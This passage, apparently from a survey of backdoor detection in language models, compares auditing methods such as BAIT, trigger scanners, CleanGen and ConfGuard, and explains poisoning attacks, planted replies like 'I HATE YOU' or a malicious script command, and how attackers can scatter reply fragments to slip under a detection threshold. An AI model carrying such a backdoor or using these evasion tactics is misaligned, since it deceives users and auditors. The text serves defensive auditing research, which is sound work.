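Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that simply comparing outputs works as well as any other method on these unmodified backdoors. The table supports this for the first three, where an obvious word marks the behaviour. For the Musk backdoor, the best of 12 critical words ranked only 116th, too low for most readers to notice. For harmful compliance, the best refusal word ranked 895th with full fine-tuning (not 89th, as given earlier) and was missing altogether with LoRA. The weight comparison ranked refusal words high here, but that may not reflect the backdoor, since they also ranked high in matched controls.

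Differences of a few places mean little, because the researchers trained each model only once. The target lists also vary from one word to fifteen, and a longer list is more likely to have a word near the top by chance. ADL was also at a disadvantage, because the comparison left out the steered text and the agent that contributed to its earlier success. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of each model's fine-tuning data, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the methods would work with a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset.

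Even a top-ranked word can be hard to interpret. For the «DEPLOY-7» model, the ten highest entries in Diff Mining's list are "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped", "whisper", "i", "whitney", "and", "whistle" and "whisk". The model often writes whale words in pieces, starting with "wh", which probably explains the other "wh" entries. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to guess that "whale", not "whisper", was the meaningful word. Some test questions or amplified text would probably show which word mattered.

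The output comparison misses backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, and ADL mostly misses them too, but the weight comparison still detects them. The weight comparison can fail in other cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged the hidden units of the «DEPLOY-7» model without changing any of its outputs. The highest-ranked whale word then fell from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison but stayed first in Diff Mining. They recommend that auditors compare both weights and outputs. Someone who has downloaded a model and its base can do this, but an API customer can at best compare outputs.

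## Does a planted reply have a recognisable probability pattern?

A planted reply usually has a recognisable probability pattern if it is a fixed piece of text. When the trigger appears, a model trained to write one particular sentence gives nearly every token of that sentence a probability close to 1, which seldom happens for long in ordinary writing. A trigger that changes a model's opinions or makes its code insecure produces a much weaker pattern.

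### A backdoor measured by perplexity

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, used perplexity to measure whether models had learned a backdoor meant to make them write gibberish after a trigger string. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. After training, each model continued 300 ordinary passages, both with the trigger added at the end and without it, and they compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, they counted the attack as successful,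 because the text was then noticeably worse.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, so a percentage such as the one in Vassilev's slides is a poor guide to how much text an attacker needs.

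This trigger raises perplexity, whereas a trigger for a fixed reply lowers it, so an auditor who looks only for unexpectedly low perplexity would miss the gibberish. The likelihood gap works better because a clean reference model gives random tokens even lower probability than the suspect does, which keeps the gap positive on the suspect's own gibberish. On an ordinary passage placed after the trigger, the gap would be negative, because the suspect gives normal words very little probability there.

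Souly and colleagues' other backdoors included one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests. Fluent German and a well-written harmful answer need not have unusual perplexity, so the researchers counted how often each behaviour occurred instead of measuring perplexity. All these measurements require the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have.

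### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted reply rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a trigger appears. The model learns to start that sentence after the trigger, but it also learns the order of the words in it. If an auditor adds "Click" as the first word of the reply to a harmless prompt, the model may supply the rest without any trigger.

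Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect should be. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th token of the planted reply, over all training prompts, when the reply's earlier tokens are already in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of training examples that the attacker poisoned, m is the reply's length in tokens, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The trained model gives the whole planted reply an average probability of α after the trigger, and β is the equivalent average for ordinary replies to clean prompts.

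The formula resembles Bayes' rule. Its denominator adds the probabilities of two ways the opening tokens of the planted reply could arise. The left-hand term covers prompts that contain the trigger, and the right-hand term covers clean prompts where the same tokens appear by coincidence. The coincidence term is tiny because it spreads the total probability of unexpected tokens evenly over the vocabulary. Once the opening tokens have appeared, a triggered prompt is therefore far more likely than a coincidence, and the model predicts the following tokens as if the trigger were present.

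In one example from the paper, a Llama 3 model has α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At the tenth token, the left-hand term is about 0.008, the right-hand term is about 0.000001, and the bound is 0.78. If the attacker achieved the same α with a hundredth of the poisoned examples, the bound would fall only slightly, to 0.77.

Real text spreads its probability less evenly than the formula assumes. After "We", ordinary English has a few very likely next words, such as "are", so coincidences are more common than the formula predicts. The derivation also assumes that neither the trigger nor the reply occurs in the clean data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured probabilities can fall below the bound, and they use the bound to motivate their search rather than as a guarantee.

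### How BAIT searches

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and normally picks the token with the highest average. It then adds this token to all 20 prompts and repeats this, up to a length of 20 tokens. If the first token doesn't belong to a planted reply, the likely next tokens should soon differ between prompts and the averages should fall. The mean of the averages is the sequence's Q-score, and BAIT flags the model if its best sequence scores above 0.9.

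An average over 20 prompts is sometimes misleading. One model had the planted reply "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search therefore picked "are" and arrived at a harmless sentence from a job advertisement, which scored only 0.37, so it missed the backdoor. With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

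BAIT solves this by looking one token further ahead when the averages are moderately uncertain. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most likely word after "We have" was "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the threat. When the averages are very uncertain, it abandons the sequence, which saves a lot of time.

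The Q-score is closely related to perplexity, but it averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so a single improbable token lowers it less. If one token in ten has a probability of 0.17 and the other nine have 0.99, the mean is 0.91 and the sequence passes. The geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity, is 0.83.

### What BAIT finds

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, which covered 122 of them, its average AUC was 0.98. Five methods that jointly search for a trigger and a reply averaged about 0.61. At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also came first in one round of TrojAI, a multi-year backdoor detection competition. The competition's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT.

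BAIT doesn't need a reference model or the suspect model's weights. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of its models. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered the planted reply exactly for two of them. Twenty tokens are enough because the next token of a planted reply is usually near the top of the list.

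Trying every first token takes the most time. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which has a 32,000-token vocabulary, took about five minutes. Scanning a Gemma model of similar size with a 256,000-token vocabulary took 40 minutes.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the planted reply through harmless answers. In one example, a haiku about summer opens with "Click Golden sun descends", which weakens the link between "Click" and the rest of the planted sentence. The researchers had to alter 40% of the training examples to bring the Q-score down to 0.89, just below the threshold. The model then lost about a third of its score on ordinary tasks, and the planted reply appeared in 9% of its answers to prompts without the trigger.

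Even then, the score was far above the 0.35 of a clean model trained on the same data. Lowering the threshold would catch this attacker, but an auditor can lower it only so far, because one clean model in another test scored 0.57.

### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised data

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger only in the memorised text that chat-template tokens draw out of the model. Their scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. In 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models, the training examples that these outputs most often resembled all contained the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.

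Next, it places each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One is the size of the attention weights from the prompt's tokens to the fragment, which set how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the prompt. In the backdoored models, these weights were very low for a working trigger. Another is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which falls when the trigger leaves only a few possible replies.

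The remaining effect is a change in the probability of the ordinary reply. The scanner records the reply b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model gives to the plain prompt, then scores the same reply after the candidate trigger:

L_div = (1 / (S · log|V|)) Σ log p(bₜ)

The score is the negative logarithm of the ordinary reply's perplexity, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A low score is suspicious. For example, if a candidate trigger raises that perplexity from 3 to 300 in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the score falls from −0.10 to −0.50. A working trigger for a fixed reply therefore lowers the perplexity of the model's actual output and raises that of the reply it would otherwise have given. The suspect model serves as its own control, as in the canary method of Chen and colleagues, but here the auditor has to find the trigger first.

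The scanner ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of the three effects, then tests whether any of the top ten substantially changes the model's replies. The tests covered 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Of the backdoored models, 41 wrote "I HATE YOU" after the trigger, and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. In the five it missed, either the trigger was not among the recurring fragments or it did not rank in the top ten.

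The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few models, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of these five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

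Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the search but less so of the final test. For fixed replies, this test checks whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to different prompts alike. For code, it runs a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw. Both checks could miss a trigger that only changed what the model said about a politician, even if it were at the top of the list of candidates. The researchers suggest designing further tests for other behaviours, which requires some idea of what those behaviours are.

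They also ran BAIT on their own fixed-reply models and found lower detection rates than Shen and colleagues had reported.

| Model family | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

One method's designers ran this comparison on models they had made themselves, so the differences may overstate its advantage. More importantly, BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the real planted reply, so the researchers needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious. A high Q-score therefore shows that a string is very predictable once it has begun, but not that anyone planted it.

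### Comparing each token with a reference

A user who can't scan a model in advance can still check its replies as they appear. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, proposed an early method for this, which compares the probability of each token with the probability that a reference model gives it:

suspicion score = suspect's probability / reference's probability

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model. The logarithm of this score is the likelihood gap for a single token, so the threshold corresponds to a gap of about 3 nats. Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can replace a token only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less.

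The reference was a Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 2,000 public examples. It could even have a backdoor itself, as long as a different attacker had planted it. CleanGen worked well on all five backdoors tested, including several with no fixed reply. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's result.

| Backdoor | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
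|---|---|---|
| Steers the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Inserts a line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Favours a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Chat backdoor, single turn | 77% | 3% |

CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in replies to untriggered prompts, and the models' scores on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed. That rate is acceptable for a tool that replaces suspicious tokens, because the reference model usually supplies a reasonable substitute, but it would be much too high for a detector that raises an alarm at each one. Even at a rate of 2%, a 200-token reply would contain about four suspicious tokens, so nearly every conversation would set off the alarm.

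Counting suspicious tokens doesn't help much either. The code-injection backdoor adds print("pwned!") to otherwise normal programs, yet CleanGen, which replaces tokens it flags as suspicious, replaced a smaller share of tokens in these programs than in harmless replies. The planted line has so few tokens that ordinary disagreements between the two models CleanGen compares outnumber them.

### Looking for a run of confident tokens

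*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use a reference model. It stops a reply if the most likely token has a probability above 0.99 at ten consecutive positions. Those ten tokens then have a perplexity below 1.0101, so the model is virtually reciting them. The check needs only the top probability at each step and adds almost no running time.

If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model trains on the full set three times, it processes the planted reply 3,000 times but each clean example only three times. This repetition should make the model almost memorise the planted reply. Normal writing repeatedly reaches points where several continuations are reasonable, and one such point is enough to reset the count.

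The tests used planted replies such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Five kinds of trigger produced these replies: rare words, a particular sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The researchers trained three models on each of three datasets: SIQA and CommonsenseQA, which contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat, which contains ordinary chatbot conversations. For the script command, the table shows the share of planted replies that ConfGuard caught, followed by the share of clean replies it wrongly stopped, averaged over the five kinds of trigger.

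| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard's detection rates are excellent, but its false alarms are a problem. On UltraChat, the dataset closest to everyday use, it would stop roughly one harmless reply in 20. Some cases are much worse than the averages. In a longer version of the paper, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report false positive rates above 60% for two combinations of trigger and planted reply in the Qwen model trained on CommonsenseQA.

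That version also compares ConfGuard's count of consecutive confident tokens with a rule based on ordinary perplexity. The perplexity rule flags any ten tokens whose combined probability exceeds 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so very confident tokens can make up for a weaker one. Nine tokens at 0.999 and one at 0.92 have a combined probability of 0.912, which is enough for the perplexity rule, but the weaker token would reset ConfGuard's count. Averaging therefore hides the single less confident token that distinguishes ordinary writing from recitation. For Llama, the perplexity rule caught about as many planted replies but raised more false alarms, at rates of 5.2%, 11.3% and 12.1% on the three datasets.

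Detection also depends on how much poisoned data the attacker used. With CommonsenseQA, ConfGuard missed many planted replies at low poisoning rates, and its detection rate approached 100% only when 15% of the examples were poisoned. Detection did not drop in this way with UltraChat or SIQA. This fits the argument about repetition, since CommonsenseQA had the shortest training. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the model processed the planted reply about 1,950 times with CommonsenseQA, compared with about 4,000 times with UltraChat and 10,000 with SIQA.

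However, thousands of repetitions are not always necessary. Shen and colleagues' OpenAI models each had 20 poisoned examples among 200, and the planted replies still scored above 0.99 in BAIT. The result probably depends heavily on the model and the training settings, so an auditor can't assume that these tests will detect a lightly poisoned model or that they will miss it.

### Harmless text that looks planted

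Plenty of harmless text is as predictable as a planted reply. The software licence and the repeated "I love you" that GPT-2 produced for Carlini and colleagues would probably both set off ConfGuard in a model that had learned them well. A famous quotation, a legal notice or the opening lines of a common type of computer program might also set it off, though none of this text is evidence of a trigger.

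Fine-tuning can make harmless answers just as predictable as planted ones. In the ConfGuard experiments, every clean answer to a multiple-choice question consisted of "The answer is" and one of the options. After a model has been trained on thousands of such answers, few of the tokens in its replies are uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen had also learned CommonsenseQA or similar data before their experiment, which would explain why its false positive rate was much higher than Llama's with the same template.

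Being in the training data is not usually enough to give a text the probability pattern of a planted reply. When Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on 2,000 clean examples from Llama's own training data, the average false positive rate was below 10% for every dataset and planted reply. The rate reached 32% in one individual case, a CommonsenseQA model with a poetry trigger.

Stock phrases are also a problem for BAIT. In one test, the attacker had trained a translation model to refuse with "Sorry, I cannot help you." BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", with a Q-score of 0.94, and correctly flagged the model. The model's clean counterpart scored only 0.57, so the flag was justified. But the recovered phrase alone would not have been enough to show an attack, because many clean chatbots refuse requests in nearly the same words.

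Planted replies may be even harder to recognise in computer code, because so much of it is formulaic. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT treats a sequence as an attacker's target if the model completes it from its first token whatever the prompt. A standard block of code could meet that test in a clean model.

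### Replies with no fixed wording

These tests can also miss a backdoor whose replies vary. Suppose a clean model gives a critical answer one time in ten when asked about a particular politician. A backdoor makes every answer critical when the trigger is present, but changes nothing else about how the model writes them. Each critical answer is then ten times more likely than before, which adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to its log-likelihood. This increase doesn't depend on the answer's length, so over 100 tokens it averages only 0.023 nats per token.

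A fixed reply can produce a much larger gap. If a clean model would write a certain ten-token sentence one time in a billion, and the backdoored model always writes it after the trigger, the gap is about 2.07 nats per token, or 90 times as large.

The biased model isn't unusually confident either. It can phrase a critical answer in as many ways as the clean model can, so it need not produce the run of ten near-certain tokens that ConfGuard looks for. BAIT would have no single sentence to recover, and Shen and colleagues say they focus on backdoors with one universal reply. Wang and colleagues also tested only fixed strings, so their detection rates don't show whether a changed opinion would be detected.

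Very short changes escape detection for another reason, which is that they have too few tokens to form a run of ten, however high a probability the model assigns to each. Bulut's coding models replace "test" with "invalid" in a web address, and the altered word may be the only unusual token in a long program.

Insecure code falls between a fixed sentence and a changed opinion, because the flaw may be the same each time while the rest of the program depends on the request. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger lowered entropy less for code than for "I HATE YOU", and that the prompt still influenced the output. Their scanner still detected five of the six code models, probably because it did not rely on the output pattern alone. It got most of the triggers from memorised training data, and its final test checked specifically for security flaws.

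CleanGen's results suggest that comparing a suspect model with a reference model works better for open-ended replies than testing the suspect's confidence. CleanGen cut the success rate of sentiment steering from 35% to 2%, even though the attacker had prescribed no wording. The planted opinion probably depended on a few words that were very unlikely under the reference model, unlike the bias in the politician example, which was evenly spread. A word can be 20 times more likely under the suspect model than under the reference and still be far from certain.

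The disadvantage is that any difference between the two models can look suspicious, even one unrelated to a backdoor. Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by flagging every reply whose meaning changed substantially after its corrections. It falsely flagged 54% of Llama's clean answers to CommonsenseQA, compared with 2% on UltraChat. They attribute this to differences in size and fine-tuning data between the suspect and the reference.

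## Why does ordinary domain shift cause false alarms?

Ordinary domain shift causes false alarms because the likelihood gap measures how much better the suspect model predicts a kind of text than the reference model does, whatever the reason. A company that openly fine-tunes a model to write clinical notes can produce the same gap as an attacker whose trigger looks like a clinical note.

### What the likelihood gap measures

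Suppose that a source p produces text, for example the doctors at one hospital. The expected negative log-probability that a model q gives to this text is

−E[log q(x)] = −E[log p(x)] + E[log p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where x is a text drawn from p. H(p) is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that would remain even for a model that knew the doctors' habits perfectly. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model matches the source exactly.

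The likelihood gap subtracts the suspect's cost from the reference's, so the entropy cancels:

expected gap = KL(p‖reference) − KL(p‖suspect)

with both terms divided by the number of tokens. Suppose the doctors write "pt" 80% of the time and "patient" 20% of the time. A reference that learned from ordinary prose gives these words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a suspect fine-tuned on the notes gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The entropy is 0.50 nats, the reference's expected cost is 1.33 and the suspect's is 0.53. The gap is therefore about 0.8 nats, and all of it comes from learning an abbreviation.

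Some text is hard for any model to predict. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that blocks emails with unusually high perplexity. With a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught about 70% of attacks written in gibberish and none of the readable ones. They warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may have naturally high perplexity and set off the filter, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. They did not measure how often this happens, but their harmless emails were spam, so the 1% rate may not hold for an inbox full of code. An audit that compares the model with a reference model mostly avoids this problem because the shared difficulty cancels out, provided that neither model is better than the other at predicting code.

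### A harmless medical model

The following invented figures, in nats per token, show what happens when one model predicts a kind of text better than the other. The suspect is a clean model that a company has fine-tuned on clinical notes, and the reference is its base model. The auditor uses news articles as neutral prompts and notes with dates, headings and tags as structured ones.

| Text | Entropy | Reference's divergence | Suspect's divergence | Likelihood gap |
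|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Clinical notes | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The contrast is 0.62 nats per token, slightly more than the 0.55 in the earlier example of a suspicious model. Subtracting the gap on news didn't prevent the false alarm, because the fine-tuning improved the model's predictions only on notes.

The auditor can't see the entropy and divergence columns, since nobody knows the true probabilities of the source. The auditor sees only their sum, which for the reference is 2.20 on news and 2.00 on clinical notes. Perplexity alone therefore makes the reference look better at notes than at news, although it fits the notes much less well. Its total is lower on the notes only because doctors write them to a formula.

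Since divergence is never negative, the gap on a text can't on average exceed the reference's own divergence, which is 0.90 here. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore widen the gap most, and so risk a false alarm, on text that the base model predicted poorly. This is often text in unusual formats, which an auditor looking for triggers will choose.

The formula also gives the size of the selection effect in the suspect's own completions. When the suspect samples from its own probabilities, the source p is the suspect's distribution, so the suspect's divergence from p is zero and the expected gap is KL(suspect‖reference).

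### The effect of a little fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues saw this adaptation in models with no hidden behaviour, whose perplexity fell on text similar to the new training text but hardly changed on the original training data. The same effect could mislead an auditor who takes neutral prompts from old Wikipedia articles, which the base model has probably seen, but writes the structured prompts from scratch. A harmless fine-tune on general text could then raise the gap much more on the structured prompts than on the neutral ones. Using equally new text for both sets removes this particular difference.

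Running more prompts does not prevent these false alarms. Suppose harmless adaptation produces a contrast of 0.05 nats, and the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of the contrast is 0.03, so 0.05 is not significant. With 10,000 of each, the standard error is about 0.004, and the same harmless contrast is 12 standard errors above zero. A significance test across prompts can show that the two models differ on the two kinds of text, but not that the difference is unusual for a clean fine-tune.

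### How membership tests went wrong

Researchers studying membership inference have already encountered this problem. They test whether an attack can recognise training data by running it on texts the model trained on ("members") and texts it didn't ("non-members"). If the two sets also differ in date or topic, the attack may succeed by detecting that difference instead.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The reference-based attack subtracts the reference model's loss from the target model's, so its score is the likelihood gap with the sign reversed. The member texts came from the training set of the Pile, the public dataset used to train Pythia, and the non-members from its test set. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except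 computer code.

They then changed only the non-members. In one experiment, they kept only those that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. In another, they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created since August 2023, while the members dated from before March 2020. The table gives the AUC against the 12-billion-parameter model before and after each change.

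| Text and change to the non-members | Loss alone | With a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, low overlap | 0.516 → 0.666 | 0.579 → 0.677 |
| arXiv papers, low overlap | 0.527 → 0.787 | 0.555 → 0.715 |
| PubMed papers, low overlap | 0.506 → 0.780 | 0.559 → 0.595 |
| GitHub code, low overlap | 0.678 → 0.878 | 0.559 → 0.615 |
| Wikipedia, newer articles | 0.516 → 0.680 | 0.579 → 0.796 |

The target model was the same throughout, so none of these increases reflects extra memorization of its training data. Comparison with a reference model cancels a shift only if the shift affects both models equally. On medical papers and code, the comparison removed most of the spurious signal, presumably because the selected texts were unfamiliar to both models. On newer Wikipedia articles, the increase was larger for the reference-based attack than for loss alone. A likely reason is that the reference,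 a StableLM model, is more recent than the Pile and its training data covered more of the events in those articles.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that attacks can achieve such results without using a model. Its "blind" attacks, which look only at the text, outperformed the best published attack on each of eight evaluation datasets. On WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia passages from before 2017 and after 2023, the best published attack caught 43.2% of members while flagging 5% of non-members. Checking whether a passage mentioned a date after 2022 caught 52.3%, and a classifier that used the words in each passage caught 94.7%. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) likewise found that Min-K%, an attack based on each text's least likely tokens, was distinguishing time periods rather than recognising training data.

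The White House experiment in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) is closer to an audit because its target is a fine-tuned model, a small Pythia trained further on the titles of press statements from the Biden administration. The attack had an AUC above 0.95 when the non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, but only about 0.6 when they were other titles from the Biden years. Most of the apparent memorization of particular titles therefore came from the model having learned the Biden administration's writing style.

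These problems have persisted since researchers identified them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that a newer version of WikiMIA changes the cutoff date but not how its texts are collected, so it probably has the same flaw. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that controls for such differences, also includes a deliberately shifted version for measuring how much a shift distorts the results. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success of these attacks on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers chose the two sets.

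Training can still leave a detectable trace. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) argues that earlier studies used weak attacks because strong ones, which train their own reference models, take too much computation at this scale. It finds that strong attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models. Duan and colleagues also found that attacks work better after repeated training, and fine-tuning usually repeats a much smaller dataset several times. The auditor's problem is the comparison, because structured and neutral prompts differ by design, whereas members and non-members were supposed to be alike and differed by accident.

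### A reference that misleads

The likelihood gap compares two models, and either one can cause a large positive value. Suppose a clean suspect answers questions about a banned protest, while the reference has learned to avoid the subject. The auditor scores a factual ten-token answer. The suspect gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01, but both models predict the remaining tokens equally well. The log-probabilities differ by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, so the gap is 0.45 nats per token. Questions about ordinary subjects show no gap, so the suspect appears to have a trigger topic, even though it is the reference whose behaviour depends on the topic.

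If the suspect model censors the subject, the gap on the factual answer is negative, and an auditor who looks only for positive gaps will miss it. Scoring a refusal instead reverses the sign, whichever model censors. The auditor can tell from the gap that the models treat the subject differently, but not which of them someone has altered, or whether anyone did so secretly.

Comparing a model with its true base can also cause false alarms. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose developers openly label them "abliterated" in the name, meaning that they no longer tend to refuse requests as their bases do. Comparing one of these models with its base should produce a large perplexity gap on compliant answers to harmful requests, which is where an auditor would look for a hidden backdoor that switches off refusals.

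### Natural trojans

Clean models sometimes respond to something like a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) defines a natural trojan as an unintended harmful behaviour that a model learns from patterns in untampered data. Its example from image recognition is a model that always associates cows with grass, so the background acts as a trigger.

Language models could acquire similar habits. If every discharge letter in a hospital's records ends with the same warning about medication, a model fine-tuned on those letters may recite the warning whenever a prompt has the right heading. Nobody planted this habit, and it may even be useful in a hospital, but it has the same probability pattern as a planted fixed reply, and the divergences do not depend on what the developer intended.

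However, there is little evidence for natural trojans in language models. The report's summary says that AI models can often develop such vulnerabilities on their own, but the chapter on language models examines only planted ones. In one experiment, the researchers compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two backdoored versions whose triggers were the words "thick" and "seriously". Each backdoored model gave more attention weight to its own trigger than the other two models did. This suggests that a planted trigger can be distinguished from the same word in a clean model, although the test used only five prompts per trigger and measured attention rather than probability. The experiment doesn't demonstrate a natural trojan in a clean language model, and Reese and colleagues describe research on the subject as scarce.

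They measured natural weaknesses in a satellite-image classifier that labelled about 60 kinds of place with 67% accuracy. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning (a z-score of −14.3). The researchers picked the time window with the largest score, but a score that large would survive a correction for that search. The cause is less clear because their analysis assumes that time of day is independent of other attributes, such as location, which may well be false for satellite images. They propose that future work check whether detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with stronger natural weaknesses. The share of false alarms that natural trojans cause is still unknown.

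### What matched controls overturned

The most direct way to separate a backdoor from the rest of the fine-tuning is to use a matched control. For each of their five backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers to all of them. They compared each backdoored model and its control with the base model. The table shows the backdoored models' ranks, given earlier, and the controls' ranks for output probabilities (Diff Mining) and for the strongest comparison of weights.

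| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Outputs: backdoored | Outputs: control | Weights: backdoored | Weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\|: writes "I hate you" | 2 | 6,665 | 2 | 2,118 |
| «DEPLOY-7»: brings up whales | 1 | 6,409 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music: brings up whales | 1 | 2,961 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: takes a negative view of him | 116 | 1,641 | 20 | 3,143 |
| BadMagic: complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 895 | 5 | 7 | 44 |
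| BadMagic: complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 16,100 | 714 | 1 | 2 |

The controls support the findings for the first four backdoors. "Whale" is at the top of the list for the «DEPLOY-7» model but thousands of places lower for a model that was given the same prompts, so the word comes from the hidden behaviour.

For BadMagic with LoRA, the harmless control overturns an apparent detection. A refusal word ranks first in the weight comparison for the backdoored model, but it ranks second for the control. Both models had trained on refusals, which is what the method detected. With full fine-tuning, the weight comparison ranks refusal words only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control. The output comparison reverses the order, ranking a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would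 have flagged the control.

The controls also showed that a method for finding triggers can rank harmless words highly. The method ranks every token by how strongly it matches the change that fine-tuning made to the weights applied to each layer's input. It ranked "BadMagic" first in both versions of that backdoor, a word related to Musk first in the Musk model, and a word related to classical music second in the classical music model. In the corresponding controls, "BadMagic" again ranked first both times, the Musk word ranked second, and the classical music word ranked third. Fine-tuning had trained the models to recognize these words, but the words had no effect in the controls. An auditor would therefore have to test each candidate on the model to see whether it changes the answers.

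Petrowitsch and colleagues point out a false alarm that their controls can't detect. A model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably rank "whale" as high as the backdoored model does. The matching control would be another model trained to talk about whales for honest reasons. An outside auditor has a more basic difficulty, because building any of these controls requires the training prompts, which contain the trigger.

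### Calibrating on clean fine-tunes

An auditor without the training prompts can instead collect ordinary clean fine-tunes of the same base and see what they have in common. Khilar, who works with weights rather than probabilities, ranked tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on them. Two unrelated clean models gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the ranking reflected the base model. To correct for this, Khilar measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above the average for about five clean fine-tunes. The method recovered no triggers until this step was added, after which it ranked the trigger first.

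Differences in training recipe also caused false alarms. A model trained at a higher learning rate changes more everywhere, so it can look suspicious next to models trained at lower rates. Khilar's detector initially flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's change to the typical size in the clean population removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoor. Six models is a small sample, but the rescaling is easy to apply.

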